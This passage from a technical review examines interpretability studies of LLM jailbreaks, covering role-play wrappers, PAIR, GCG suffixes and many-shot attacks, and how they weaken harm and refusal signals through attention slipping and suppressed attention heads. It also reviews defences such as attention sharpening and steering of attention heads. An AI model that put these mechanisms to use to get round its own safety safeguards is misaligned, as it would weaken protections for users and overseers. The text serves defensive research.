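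Without a wrapper, the models refused between 41% and 99% of harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. Averaged over the four wrappers, the rates fell to between 0% and 10%. To see what had happened to the harm signal, Chowdhury and colleagues took the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without the wrapper, r, and with it, δ. They measured how much of the original difference remained:

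retention = (δ·r) / ‖r‖²

A value of 1 means the difference is as strong in the original direction as it was without the wrapper, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. In the two-number example, both r and δ are (2, 0), so retention is 1 even though the cosine fell. Any change the wrapper makes equally to harmful and harmless requests cancels out.

| Late layers, AdvBench, three models | Retention |
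|---|---|
| At the request, when role-play stopped the refusal | 0.75–0.80 |
| At the start of the answer, when role-play stopped the refusal | 0.09–0.14 |
| At the start of the answer, when the model still refused | 0.26–0.30 |

When role-play worked, most of the harm signal was still present at the request, but little of it appeared in the tokens from which the model begins its answer. In Gemma, the difference vector at those tokens shrank to about a quarter of its original length, so the signal had weakened, not just changed direction. The last row shows that a model can still refuse with less than a third of the usual signal.

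One flaw in the comparison is that the Llama and Qwen models received a short system message with the plain requests and none with the wrapped ones. Gemma had no system message in either case, and its figures were similar (0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer when the refusal disappeared).

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind. They took 850 AutoDAN prompts, replaced the harmful content with harmless content, and checked whether the harm concept was still active.

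| Model | Harmless AutoDAN prompts with the harm concept active |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 81% |
| Vicuna 7B | 9% |
| Llama-3 8B | 7% |
| Llama-2 7B | 3% |

In Mistral-7B and Vicuna 13B, the role-play alone usually activates the harm concept, so its activation is almost no evidence of whether the request itself is harmful. These models may have learned to associate that style of prompt with harm, as Claude v1.3 apparently did.

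The results for Vicuna 7B best support Zhang and colleagues' position. The harm concept was active on few of the harmless role-plays, and the detector, which requires that concept to be active, had an accuracy of 0.97 on the harmful ones. AutoDAN still succeeded 96% of the time against this model when the model had no added defence. The hidden state at the end of the prompt evidently distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in most cases, even though the model answered the harmful ones.

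This can be true even if very little of the signal's original strength remains. Retention measures the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts, whereas a detector depends on that difference relative to the variation between prompts. If harmful prompts score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and scores vary by about 0.3 either way, a wrapper that cuts the difference to 1 leaves the two groups perfectly separable. The signal might still be too weak for later modules to produce a refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues did not test AutoDAN or Vicuna, so this is only a possible way to reconcile the results.

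### Persuasion and rewriting

There is less evidence about persuasion specifically. The clearest comes from Jiachen Zhao and colleagues, who found that Qwen2 still internally represented most of the successful persuasion prompts as harmful. PAIR is a similar attack, since it often adds a scene or a justification to the requests it rewrites.

The studies of PAIR agree more than their conclusions suggest. In *HARC*, the refusal signal at the end of the prompt remained active on successful PAIR prompts. The probes used by He and colleagues, which were also applied at the end of the prompt, classified PAIR prompts as harmful by the final layers of Llama-2 7B. When they converted the hidden states of one PAIR prompt into words, refusal words were highly probable from the middle layers onwards. Zhang and colleagues' harm direction for PAIR in the same model gave "Sorry" and "cannot". All of these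 results could be measurements of refusal.

Only *HARC* also measured harmfulness separately from refusal, at the last token of the instruction, and that measurement had turned negative. The "harm" that survives PAIR in the other two studies may therefore be mostly a push towards refusal. However, Weng and colleagues found only weak refusal writing under PAIR, which doesn't fit this explanation.

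One possible explanation for an active refusal signal in a successful jailbreak is that the model starts to refuse and then answers anyway. He et al. found that some jailbreak prompts produced a refusal in the first few words, followed by an answer. Anyone who read only the hidden state before the first word would see a normal refusal forming.

A low harm reading would be partly correct if the jailbreak had made the request vaguer or less dangerous. Role-play usually leaves the request as it was, but PAIR can change its wording and even its content. To measure whether recognition failed, a study would have to check that the rewritten request is still as harmful as the original.

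### One mechanism or several

If all framing attacks worked in the same way, a single repair might stop them. Ball and colleagues looked for a common mechanism by computing a "jailbreak vector" for each type of attack:

v = mean of (h with the jailbreak − h without it)

Here h is again the hidden state at the end of the instruction in a middle layer. The vectors for different attacks pointed in broadly similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers then ran the model on 20 successful examples of each attack, subtracting one attack's vector at every token.

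| Intervention | Effect on successful jailbreaks (all 100% before) |
|---|---|
| Subtracting a jailbreak vector | 0–14% still succeeded, averaged over attacks |
| Subtracting a random vector of the same length | 57–71% still succeeded |

Even the vector from meaningless suffixes stopped every example in the three models Ball and colleagues tested it on. The vectors also worked in reverse. When the researchers added them to plain harmful requests, the models answered 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The random vector also tended to spoil the answers, sometimes producing broken text, whereas most of the jailbreak vectors led to a direct refusal.

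These vectors clearly share something that affects refusal, but the attacks may produce that shared effect in quite different ways. Suppose that the first of two numbers controls refusal and a plain harmful request sits at (3, 0). Role-play shifts it by (−4, 2) and a poem by (−4, −2), so the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The poem leaves the request at (−1, −2). Subtracting the role-play vector moves it to (3, −4), which restores the first number exactly. The model would refuse again, even though the poem and the role-play changed the second number in opposite directions.

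Such an intervention can also produce refusals without restoring the model's ability to recognize harm. Chowdhury and colleagues tried a similar edit, which reversed the average effect of adding a scenario to the wrapper. It cut harmful answers to requests they had not used to build it by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The success of Ball and colleagues' vectors is hard to interpret without a similar measurement on harmless prompts.

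Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, and the probes often failed on attacks left out of training. This suggests that jailbreaks work through many mechanisms. If every successful attack simply weakened one refusal signal, a probe should have been able to learn that signal from some attacks and find it in the rest. The probes may also have failed partly because of how success was labelled. Kirch and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was clearly harmful and specific, so a vague or incoherent answer counted as a failure, as did a refusal. The probes therefore had to predict the quality of the answer as well as whether the model would give one.

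The attacks also differed greatly in how often they worked. The median success rate ranged from 2% in Llama-3.2-3B to 26% in Ministral-8B, where the best attack exceeded 90%. These differences make it more likely that the probes had partly learned which wrappers tend to work. In Llama-3.2-3B, the best attack succeeded on only 14% of requests, about 42 of the 300, which leaves few successes for testing a probe on a new attack.

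Kirch and colleagues' causal tests do not settle the question either, because they used 100 plain harmful requests. The results show that the features can affect compliance, but not that a given wrapper works by changing them. Kirch and colleagues also leave open the possibility of a universal feature that their probes could not detect.

Zhang and colleagues' detector transferred better between attacks than Kirch and colleagues' probes. When they set it up on Mistral-7B with prompts from one attack and tested it on another, its accuracy was usually above 0.84. The main exception was Puzzler, which gives the model indirect clues in place of the request. The detector relies on a broad difference between plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which different attacks may share. Kirch and colleagues' probes had the harder task of distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones.

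The results are compatible if different wrappers disturb the model in different ways but often have the same effect on refusal. *HARC* supports the idea that the disturbances differ, since its three attacks affected harmfulness and refusal differently. Ball and colleagues' interventions support the idea that the effect on refusal is often shared. PAIR may be an exception to that shared effect, because the refusal signal remained so active in *HARC*.

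### Role-play as a conflict between objectives

Role-play looks like a case of competing objectives. Developers train models to play parts and follow directions, and a role-play wrapper makes refusing conflict with both. If so, the harm signal should still be present, and strengthening either the tendency to refuse or the tendency to comply should be able to change whether the model refuses.

There is good evidence for the first prediction. Chowdhury and colleagues found that most of the harm signal survived at the request, and the persona in *HARC* left the harmfulness signal intact. But these results would also fit mismatched generalization, if safety training never connected harm in a fictional setting to refusal.

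Zhang and colleagues ran experiments relevant to the second prediction. Whenever their detector flagged a prompt, they strengthened the harm concept, weakened the jailbreak concept, or did both. The figures below are AutoDAN's success rates on Mistral-7B, with 50 prompts per condition.

| Intervention | AutoDAN success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Weaken the jailbreak concept | 68% |
| Strengthen the harm concept | 56% |
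| Both | 0% |

Weakening only the jailbreak concept cut the average success rate across all nine attacks and five models from 61% to 12%. Strengthening only the harm concept cut it to 13%, and doing both cut it to 2%. This would be expected if the two concepts pushed the model in opposite directions. However, the harm direction resembles refusal, so strengthening it would probably stop a jailbreak whatever the cause. The effect of weakening the jailbreak concept is better evidence, but that direction contains every average difference between jailbreaks and plain requests, including any loss of refusal.

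Chowdhury and colleagues changed the wrapper instead. They divided each wrapper into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the answer's format, and tested all eight combinations. The share of harmful answers, averaged over models, benchmarks and wrappers, changed as follows.

| Part added | Already in the wrapper | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closing instructions | Scenario | +53.7 points |
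| Scenario | Closing instructions | +38.4 points |
| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | +12.4 points |

The large effect of the closing instructions fits the idea that a model's tendency to follow instructions competes with its safety training. It also fits Wei and colleagues' finding that reversing an attack's instructions made it fail. The scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present. This pattern would occur if the model complied only when their combined effect passed a threshold, because each may be too weak to overcome a refusal alone but strong enough with the other. The persona added comparatively little, so "role-play" may be a misleading name for why these wrappers work.

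The weak refusal signal at the start of the answer is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the theory, in which refusal forms at full strength and is then outweighed. In *HARC*, the persona lowered the signal before the model had written anything. Competition could still be responsible if it takes place in earlier layers and the signal at the end of the prompt reflects the result. Testing this would require tracing the signals for and against refusal through the layers during the role-play. Ball and colleagues made a start by computing a helpfulness direction in Vicuna 13B. Helpfulness tended to rise where harmfulness fell, but they could not tell whether the jailbreaks had shifted the balance between the two.

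In some cases the conflict is visible in the reply. He et al. tracked the refusal signal token by token as Llama-2 7B responded to one AutoDAN prompt. The signal was strong at first, and the model began to refuse. After a few words the signal faded, and the model carried out the task.

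## Suffixes and templates that draw attention away from the request

In Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play tests, most of the harm signal was still present at the request, but little of it reached the tokens from which the model starts its answer. Attention heads carry information from the request to those tokens, so one possible cause is that the wrapper draws their attention elsewhere and they copy less of the signal.

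Many descriptions of jailbreaks use the word "attention" loosely. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of attacks, has a category for complex or overwhelming prompts that "divert the attention of the model away from safety constraints". Here "attention" has roughly its everyday meaning, since safety constraints are not tokens that an attention head could attend to. The testable version of the claim is that jailbreaks lower the request's attention share, the fraction of a head's attention that falls on the request's tokens.

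### Attention slipping

Hu and colleagues measured attention share at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces the first word of its reply. Their attention rate divides the share with the wrapper by the share without it, so a rate of 1 means no change. They ran GCG, the automated suffix search, for 2,000 steps on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, always with a 60-token suffix. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B). In Gemma, the median rate across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell clearly in the other three models. They call this decline attention slipping.

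The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so the fall in the rate must come from which tokens it contains. A growing suffix would have lowered the rate even if the new tokens were filler, because any added text takes some attention from the request. If the scores of the request and template tokens stayed the same, a fall from 0.8 to 0.3 means that the suffix went from receiving a quarter as much attention as the rest of the prompt to receiving 2.3 times as much, which is about a ninefold increase.

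This comparison doesn't show that the finished suffix attracts more attention than ordinary writing would. In the earlier example with equal scores, adding 60 tokens cut the rate to 0.4, which is not much higher than 0.3. The starting figure of 0.8 may be the unusual one, because searches of this kind usually begin with filler, such as a repeated punctuation mark, which a model may largely ignore. Real attention scores are far from equal, so the example shows only that this explanation is possible. Measuring the rate with 60 tokens of harmless prose after the same requests would show whether the finished suffix attracts more attention than ordinary writing.

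At a rate of 0.3, the output of a head that copies the same content from the request as before still contains 30% of the original contribution, which a probe might detect.

### Undoing an attack by masking it

GCG's search goes through many failed suffixes before it finds one that works, which gives researchers a series to measure. Other attacks don't always produce such a series, so Hu and colleagues made one from finished jailbreak prompts. They replaced a random 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the wrapper's tokens with the placeholder "x" and left the request unchanged.

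GCG, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking all succeeded more often, and the request received less attention, as more of the wrapper was left intact. Many-shot jailbreaking puts invented dialogues of an assistant answering harmful questions before the request. Attention slipping therefore also occurs with readable wrappers, including ones placed before the request.

Masking keeps the prompt at about the same length, but a row of identical placeholders is a poor substitute for ordinary text. A harmless story of the same length might attract as much attention as a role-play template without causing a jailbreak. Masking also removes the wrapper's instructions and fictional scene along with whatever attracted the attention, so attack success and attention would change together even if neither affected the other.

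The same problem affects the researchers' tests of two defences. Token Highlighter weakens the tokens that contribute most to a compliant reply, while SmoothLLM randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the model's responses. Making either defence stronger lowered GCG's success rate and raised the attention rate. But both defences alter the suffix, which might stop it from working for reasons unrelated to attention.

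### When the request keeps the attention

A jailbreak can also succeed while the model's attention stays mainly on the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found this in most layers when the added text came before the request.

This can be consistent with the results for many-shot jailbreaking because the two measures differ. Hu and colleagues compared the request's attention with its own earlier level. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the opening of a compliant reply, and compared the average weight on a request token with the average weight on an added token. For example, a 20-token request might have an attention share of 0.6 by itself and 0.4 after 20 tokens are added, with the added tokens receiving 0.1. The attention rate would then be 0.67, and each request token would still receive four times as much attention as each added token.

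Unlike a suffix, text placed before the request can alter the request's hidden states, so a head could attend fully to the request and still copy less information about harm. Attention share would not reflect this loss. Eddoubi and colleagues recommend combining attention with measures such as the refusal direction.

### The route from the suffix to the reply

To find out whether a suffix works through attention, researchers have to change the attention and observe the effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues found in knockout experiments that GCG depends on the connection from the suffix to the template tokens at the end of the prompt. In a patching experiment, they changed the attention outputs at those same tokens, which usually turned failed attacks into successful ones.

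The two interventions are much stronger evidence than a fall in attention share. The knockout shows that successful attacks need this route, and the patching shows that a change at the end of the route is often sufficient. They also locate the disturbance at the tokens where, according to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, hidden states begin to reflect whether the model will refuse.

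Ben-Tov and colleagues call the effect hijacking because the suffix contributes an unusually large share of the attention output at the template tokens, which they measure with a dominance score. More universal suffixes, meaning those that work on more harmful requests beyond the ones used to create them, had higher dominance scores.

The researchers then strengthened the hijacking, which made GCG suffixes up to five times as universal. Weakening it inside the model at least halved the attack's success, with little effect on the model's usefulness. Because both changes had the expected effect, dominance is probably not just a by-product of a successful search. But many attacks may still have worked after the mitigation, so GCG may also work in other ways, or the mitigation may have only partly suppressed the hijacking.

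### Displacing the request or opposing refusal

A dominant suffix could prevent a refusal in two ways. It could displace the request, leaving too little information about harm to trigger a refusal. This would weaken the model's recognition of harm where the reply begins. Or the content copied from the suffix could itself make a refusal less likely, possibly without weakening that recognition.

In an example with invented numbers, one head puts 50% of its attention on the request when there is no suffix. The head adds 10 units of refusal signal for each unit of attention on the request and none for attention on the template. When a suffix takes 70% of the head's attention, the request's share falls to 15%.

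| Condition | Refusal signal from the request | From the suffix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 5 | none | 5 |
| Suffix with neutral content | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Suffix that opposes refusal | 1.5 | −2.8 | −1.3 |

The attention rate is 0.3 with either suffix, so it doesn't distinguish them. A knockout doesn't either, because it removes the suffix's contribution and returns the lost attention to the request, which brings the total back to 5 in both cases. The patching experiment has the same limitation, since the transplanted attention output contains both the suffix's contribution and the effect of the lost attention. To separate these effects, a researcher could keep the attention weights fixed and remove only the content that heads copy from the suffix. If the suffix works mainly by drawing attention away from the request, the attack should still succeed.

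Some evidence suggests that suffixes oppose refusal. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* studies attention sinks, which are tokens that receive far more attention than others, such as punctuation and the marker that begins a text. Tokens in adversarial suffixes often became sinks. In relative terms, weakening the sinks' influence cut attack success by up to 84%, and amplifying it raised success by up to 276%. An increase of 276% multiplies the success rate by 3.76, so in that case the original attack can't have worked more than about 27% of the time.

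The changes caused by the sinks lay along the refusal direction and accumulated over the layers, so the hidden state became less and less aligned with refusal. This resembles the last row of the table more than the middle one, although a loss of signal from the request could also contribute. This result does not show that the model stopped recognizing harm, because the harmfulness direction can differ from the refusal direction.

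*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) found that some attention heads involved in safety can withstand being switched off (ablation) but not having their attention misdirected. This suggests that what a misdirected head copies in place of the request matters, as well as the loss of the request's information, because a head that is switched off also copies nothing from the request. Yin and colleagues found token-level evidence that a wrapper itself suppresses some attention heads in early layers, so suffixes are not the only text that can have such effects.

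### Attention sharpening

Hu and colleagues also tried to reverse attention slipping directly. Their defence, attention sharpening, changes the step that turns attention scores into weights:

α′_i = A · e^(s_i/T) / (sum of e^(s_j/T) over all prompt tokens j)

Here s_i is the usual score for token i, and A is the total attention the prompt received before the change, so the prompt as a whole keeps the same amount of attention. A temperature T of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and a lower T moves attention from low-scoring tokens to high-scoring ones. If all attention is on the prompt, this is the same as raising each weight to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1.

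The formula contains nothing about harm and does not identify the request. Whether the request gains attention depends on which individual tokens already stand out. Two invented prompts illustrate this for T = 0.4.

| Weights before sharpening | Request's share before | Request's share after |
|---|---|---|
| One request token at 0.20, eight suffix tokens at 0.10 each | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Four request tokens at 0.15 each, one suffix token at 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

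Hu and colleagues give two ways that sharpening attention could stop an attack. Attention may concentrate on the request and trigger a refusal, or it may concentrate on the wrapper, so that the model misses the request and fails to give the harmful answer. The first would restore the signal that the attack had weakened, while the second would weaken it further even though the attack failed.

The researchers tested the defence on prompts from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking that had already succeeded, so the success rate without a defence was 100%. They measured ordinary usefulness as the share of a model's answers to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions that GPT-4 judged better than an older OpenAI model's. For each model, they chose a temperature that balanced a low attack success rate with usefulness.

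| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without defence | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |
| Average | 51% | 83.2% | 80.7% |

On average, the sharpening defence stopped about half of the attacks and lowered the win rate by 2.4 points. Token Highlighter, which alters the prompt's tokens instead of the attention formula, did about as well, with an average attack success of 48% and a win rate of 82.9%. Sharpening's practical advantage is that it adds no computation.

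These results don't establish that sharpening restored attention to the request, so we can't infer from them that losing attention caused the jailbreaks. A classifier judged only whether each reply was an instance of the harmful behaviour, so a refusal and an irrelevant answer both counted as a successful defence. An irrelevant answer belongs in the top row of the table of four outcomes, where the model does not understand the input.

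The small drop in AlpacaEval win rate at lower temperatures is some evidence against general confusion, because a model that could no longer follow instructions would do badly on that benchmark. But ordinary instructions contain no adversarial suffix. If a suffix contains attention sinks, sharpening could send even more attention to them and leave too little on the request for the model to process it, while answers to ordinary prompts stay nearly as good as before. The second invented prompt illustrates this. Many prompts also contain harmless sinks, such as the first token, and sharpening could draw attention to those and away from both the request and the wrapper.

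Hu and colleagues also ran GCG's search against models that already had the defence in place. Averaged over the four models, attack success was 42% at T = 1, 34% at T = 0.4 and 23% at T = 0.2. Nearly all of the reduction came from the more vulnerable models. Qwen's rate fell from 63% at T = 1 to 11% at T = 0.2, while Llama's fell only from 11% to 9%.

This rules out the simplest objection, that the defence only breaks suffixes designed for the original attention formula. But GCG chooses its tokens using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. When nearly all of a head's attention is on one token, small changes to the scores barely affect the weights, so the gradients may guide the search poorly. Success rates could then have fallen because good suffixes became harder to find, even if the model was no better at recognizing harm.

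A more informative test would sort the responses to blocked attacks into refusals and irrelevant answers, then measure attention share and the harm signal at the template tokens with sharpening on. If sharpening restores recognition, the signal should rise for harmful requests but not for harmless ones with the same suffix. If it only makes the model miss the request, the two kinds of request should become harder to tell apart.

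### Sensitive words and the spread of attention

Some attacks are designed to lower a model's attention to sensitive words. Pu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feint and Attack*, measure how much attention those words receive, and propose a defence based on the entropy of the attention weights:

H = −(sum of α_i log α_i)

Entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its attention. It is 0 if all the attention falls on one token and log n if n tokens share it equally. The defence uses entropy to correct how the model distributes attention over a prompt.

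Both measures have limits as evidence about harm. Attention to sensitive words depends on which words the researchers include, and harmless questions can be full of alarming words, as prompts in XSTest show. Entropy depends on the length of the text. Attention spread evenly over 40 tokens has an entropy of 3.7, compared with 6.0 for 400 tokens, so a long harmless document can have higher entropy than a short attack.

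In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) had already linked sharper attention to refusal while studying pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it smaller. They removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, without further training, and tested the pruned models on 225 harmful tasks in ten jailbreak templates.

Refusals increased up to 20% pruning and fell at 30%. Average attention entropy decreased with pruning and levelled off at 20%. The share of attention from the request's tokens that went to other request tokens instead of the template also peaked at 20%. This share describes how the model builds the hidden states of the request, while Hu and colleagues' attention rate measures the later attention from the end of the prompt to those states. The share is therefore better suited to templates whose text comes before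 the request.

Attention was about as sharp at 30% pruning as at 20%, but the model refused less at 30%, so sharpness alone does not explain the refusals. The location of the attention fits the refusals better, but with only four pruning levels, their shared peak could be a coincidence. At 20% pruning, the model also predicted the text of jailbreak templates less well than the original model did, so it may have refused more because the templates were less predictable to it.

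Hasan and colleagues also ran GCG on ten requests at each level of pruning. The attack succeeded on four requests with the original model, five at 10% pruning, four at 20%, none at 30% and four at 40%. Pruning gave no protection against the suffixes at 20%, the level at which the model refused the written templates most often. The zero at 30% is weak evidence that pruning helps, especially since the attack worked as well at 40% as on the original model.

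## Which attention heads fall silent and which keep signalling

An average over many attention heads, such as an attention rate, can hide heads that react to a jailbreak in opposite ways. A single head can also matter a great deal. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) ranked heads by how much removing them changed a model's internal response to harmful requests, and removing the top-ranked head raised the attack success rate to 0.72. The ranking identifies heads that refusal depends on, but a jailbreak might disturb different ones.

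Yin and colleagues compared individual attention heads with and without a successful jailbreak, mainly in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They used harmless instructions from Alpaca, harmful requests that the model refused, and jailbreak versions of the same requests that it answered. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR. Both models resisted most of the attacks, so about 10,000 attempts yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

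### Tracing the refusal direction to single heads

Yin and colleagues first computed a refusal direction r with Arditi and colleagues' method, in layer 12 of Llama-3 and layer 14 of Llama-2. They then worked backwards to find what each earlier head contributes to it. The method relies on a property of matrices:

(Wx)·r = x·(Wᵀr)

Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Measuring the output Wx along r gives the same number as measuring the input x along a different direction, Wᵀr. Suppose W adds twice a vector's second number to its first, so that (3, 1) becomes (5, 1). The output measures 5 along r = (1, 0), and the input measures 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 along Wᵀr = (1, 2).

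An attention head applies two matrices of this kind. W_V converts each token's hidden state into a shorter list of numbers, the head mixes these lists according to its attention weights, and W_O converts the mixture o into an update to the residual stream. This gives two directions for each head:

r_v = W_Oᵀ r

r_in = W_Vᵀ r_v

The component of the mixture along r_v adds to the refusal signal, as does the component of the incoming hidden states along r_in. The researchers summed r_in over all the heads in a layer to get the direction for the layer below, and repeated this down to the first layer. A head's score for a prompt is o·r_v, measured at the end of the instruction.

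The scores are approximate because the calculation leaves out the rescaling before each module and the MLPs, which Weng and colleagues found contribute most of the refusal signal. As published, it also follows only routes that pass through a head in every layer. The residual stream also carries a head's output forward unchanged, so an exact version would add r itself to the sum at each step. The interventions described below are therefore better evidence than the scores that particular heads matter.

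### Sorting heads by overlap

To sort the heads, Yin and colleagues estimated how each head's scores were distributed on each type of prompt, then measured how much two distributions overlap:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The result is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no scores in common. The researchers used a cut-off of 0.5. For two bell curves of equal width, a result of 0.5 means the averages are about 1.35 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83.

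The researchers first kept the heads whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlapped by less than 0.5. For each of these heads, they then compared its scores on refused requests with its scores on successful jailbreaks. If the overlap was above 0.5, they counted the head as stable under attack. If it was below 0.5, they classified the head by whether its average score fell or rose under the jailbreaks.

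| Group | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed (score falls) | 21 | 20 |
| Persistent (score rises) | 17 | 19 |

The researchers call the suppressed heads "adversarially compromised" and the persistent heads "safety-aligned". More than 60% of the suppressed heads are in layers 0 to 3, while the persistent heads are mostly in layers 5 to 12.

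The term "persistent" is slightly misleading, because a head qualifies only if the attack raises its score. Heads that respond to a jailbreak much as they do to a plain harmful request are in the stable group, which is larger than the other two groups combined in both models. These stable heads may be better evidence that a harm signal survives, although Yin and colleagues focus on the persistent ones in their explanation.

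The size of each group depends heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3, a cut-off of 0.3 gives 1 suppressed and 2 persistent heads, 0.4 gives 7 and 8, and 0.6 gives 45 and 51. The researchers changed both cut-offs together, so a stricter setting also leaves fewer candidates for the second step. Even so, attacks seem to shift most of these heads moderately and few drastically.

The position of the suppressed heads also limits what they can detect. A head in the first layer reads each token's initial representation, before any other token has influenced it. It can respond to words common in harmful requests, but not to the meaning of the whole request. Both suppressed heads that Yin and colleagues plot in detail are in this layer. In the Llama-2 example, scores peaked at about 0.3 for plain harmful requests and −0.2 for jailbreaks. Part of what attacks suppress may therefore be closer to a tally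 of suspicious words than to recognition of harm, though later layers could build on that tally.

### Pushing the early heads down

To test whether suppressing these heads can cause a jailbreak, Yin and colleagues imitated the effect on plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused. At the end of the instruction, they changed a head's mixture as follows:

o′ = o − 0.8 r_v

They did this to more and more suppressed heads, starting from the first layer, and counted how often the model complied.

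| Heads changed | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0% | about 0% |
| 8 suppressed heads | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| All suppressed heads (21 and 20) | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| The same number of random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |

Pushing a few early heads away from refusal is enough to make these two models comply. It is less certain that real jailbreaks work this way, and the researchers claim only that the push is sufficient. Their edit subtracts the same amount from a head whatever its score, so it may be stronger than what an attack does. They chose a factor of 0.8 because smaller values had almost no effect and larger ones destabilized the replies.

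The random heads may also be too weak a comparison. Yin and colleagues do not say whether the random heads came from the same early layers, where a change has more layers left to grow through. Pushing random heads from layers 0 to 3 by the same amount would test whether the suppressed heads are special or early heads in general are easy to disrupt.

Some of the published replies also raise doubts about what the intervention does. In one, Llama-3 no longer refused a question about getting around a screening system, but it began a guide to using the system instead. The model may have stopped recognizing the harmful aim. In another, Llama-2 opened with a refusal and then wrote the text it had just refused to write. The experiment counted compliance without measuring the harm signal, so it can't show which of these is typical.

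In the larger Llama-3-70B, Yin and colleagues found 62 suppressed heads, again in the early layers. Changing eight of them raised compliance only from 6% to about 7%, but changing 20 raised it to 76% and changing 40 raised it to 97%. Those 40 heads were 2.3% of the heads analysed, a similar share to the eight heads in the smaller model (1.9%). The test used only 50 requests, and the researchers had sorted the heads using only 40 successful jailbreaks.

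Pushing attention heads against refusal may have a very different effect from removing their signal. *From Detection to Refusal* studied detection heads, which shift their attention to a harmful word when it replaces a neutral one. It replaced these heads' output in a harmful run with their output from a neutral run. In Llama-3-8B, the exception among the models, this swap accounted for only 0.7% of the difference in the refusal heads' contribution. Yin and colleagues' push against refusal led the same model to comply with nearly every request. The comparison is loose because the studies chose their heads differently and measured different outcomes.

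Strengthening such heads does help during an attack. In *From Detection to Refusal*, doubling the output of the detection heads raised the share of safe replies under GCG from 72% to 97% in Llama-3-8B and from 55% to 68% in Llama-2-7B. A reply counted as safe if a classifier did not judge it harmful, so some of the gain could come from replies that were merely unhelpful.

### What the wrapper contributes

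As with suffixes, a wrapper could lower the suppressed heads' scores by taking attention from the request or by supplying content that opposes refusal. To find out, Yin and colleagues divided each head's score among the tokens it reads:

contribution of token k = a_k (v_k·r_v − μ) / σ

Here a_k is the attention weight on the token, and v_k is its hidden state after multiplication by W_V. The average μ and standard deviation σ come from harmless prompts, so a total of zero means the head responds as it would to an ordinary instruction. The researchers then added up the contributions of the request's tokens and the wrapper's tokens separately.

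The request's tokens contributed about the same in both groups, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The groups differed in the contribution of the wrapper's tokens, which had a median of about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the persistent ones. In Llama-3-70B, those medians were about −4 and +2.

Part of this result follows from how the researchers defined the groups, which required one to fall under attack and the other to rise. But the definitions didn't determine which tokens the change came from, and it did not come from the request's tokens. The contribution of −1.5 is also hard to explain by lost attention alone. If a wrapper took attention from the request and supplied neutral content, a head's score should drift back towards zero. Instead, this contribution takes the score well below the level for harmless prompts, which suggests active suppression.

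Attention may still have moved away from the request. All of these heads distinguished plain harmful requests from harmless ones, probably by more than one standard deviation for most of them. In a jailbreak, the same requests contributed almost nothing to the typical head in either group. A loss of attention would produce this result, although a median near zero could also result from positive and negative contributions that cancel out across heads. Applying the same calculation to the plain requests would show how much of their contribution disappeared in the jailbreak.

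If the persistent heads' high scores come almost entirely from the wrapper, those scores provide little direct evidence that the model still recognizes harm in the request.

### How much of the signal survives

Yin and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks bypass refusal without fully eliminating the internal signs of harm, though in the abstract on the conference website they write only that attacks "may not fully eliminate" these signals. To measure the remaining signals, they averaged the absolute activation of heads in the middle layers, starting at about the layer of the refusal direction. They then suppressed the persistent heads during the attack, using the same edit as before.

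| Condition | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.0086 | 0.397 | 0.0045 |
| Successful jailbreak | 0.0062 | 0.222 | 0.0040 |
| Jailbreak, persistent heads pushed down | 0.0053 | 0.181 | 0.0034 |

The jailbreaks reduced activation by 28% in Llama-3-8B, 44% in Llama-2-7B and 11% in the 70B model. Considerable activation remained in all three, but "robust" is too strong a word when one of the two main models lost almost half.

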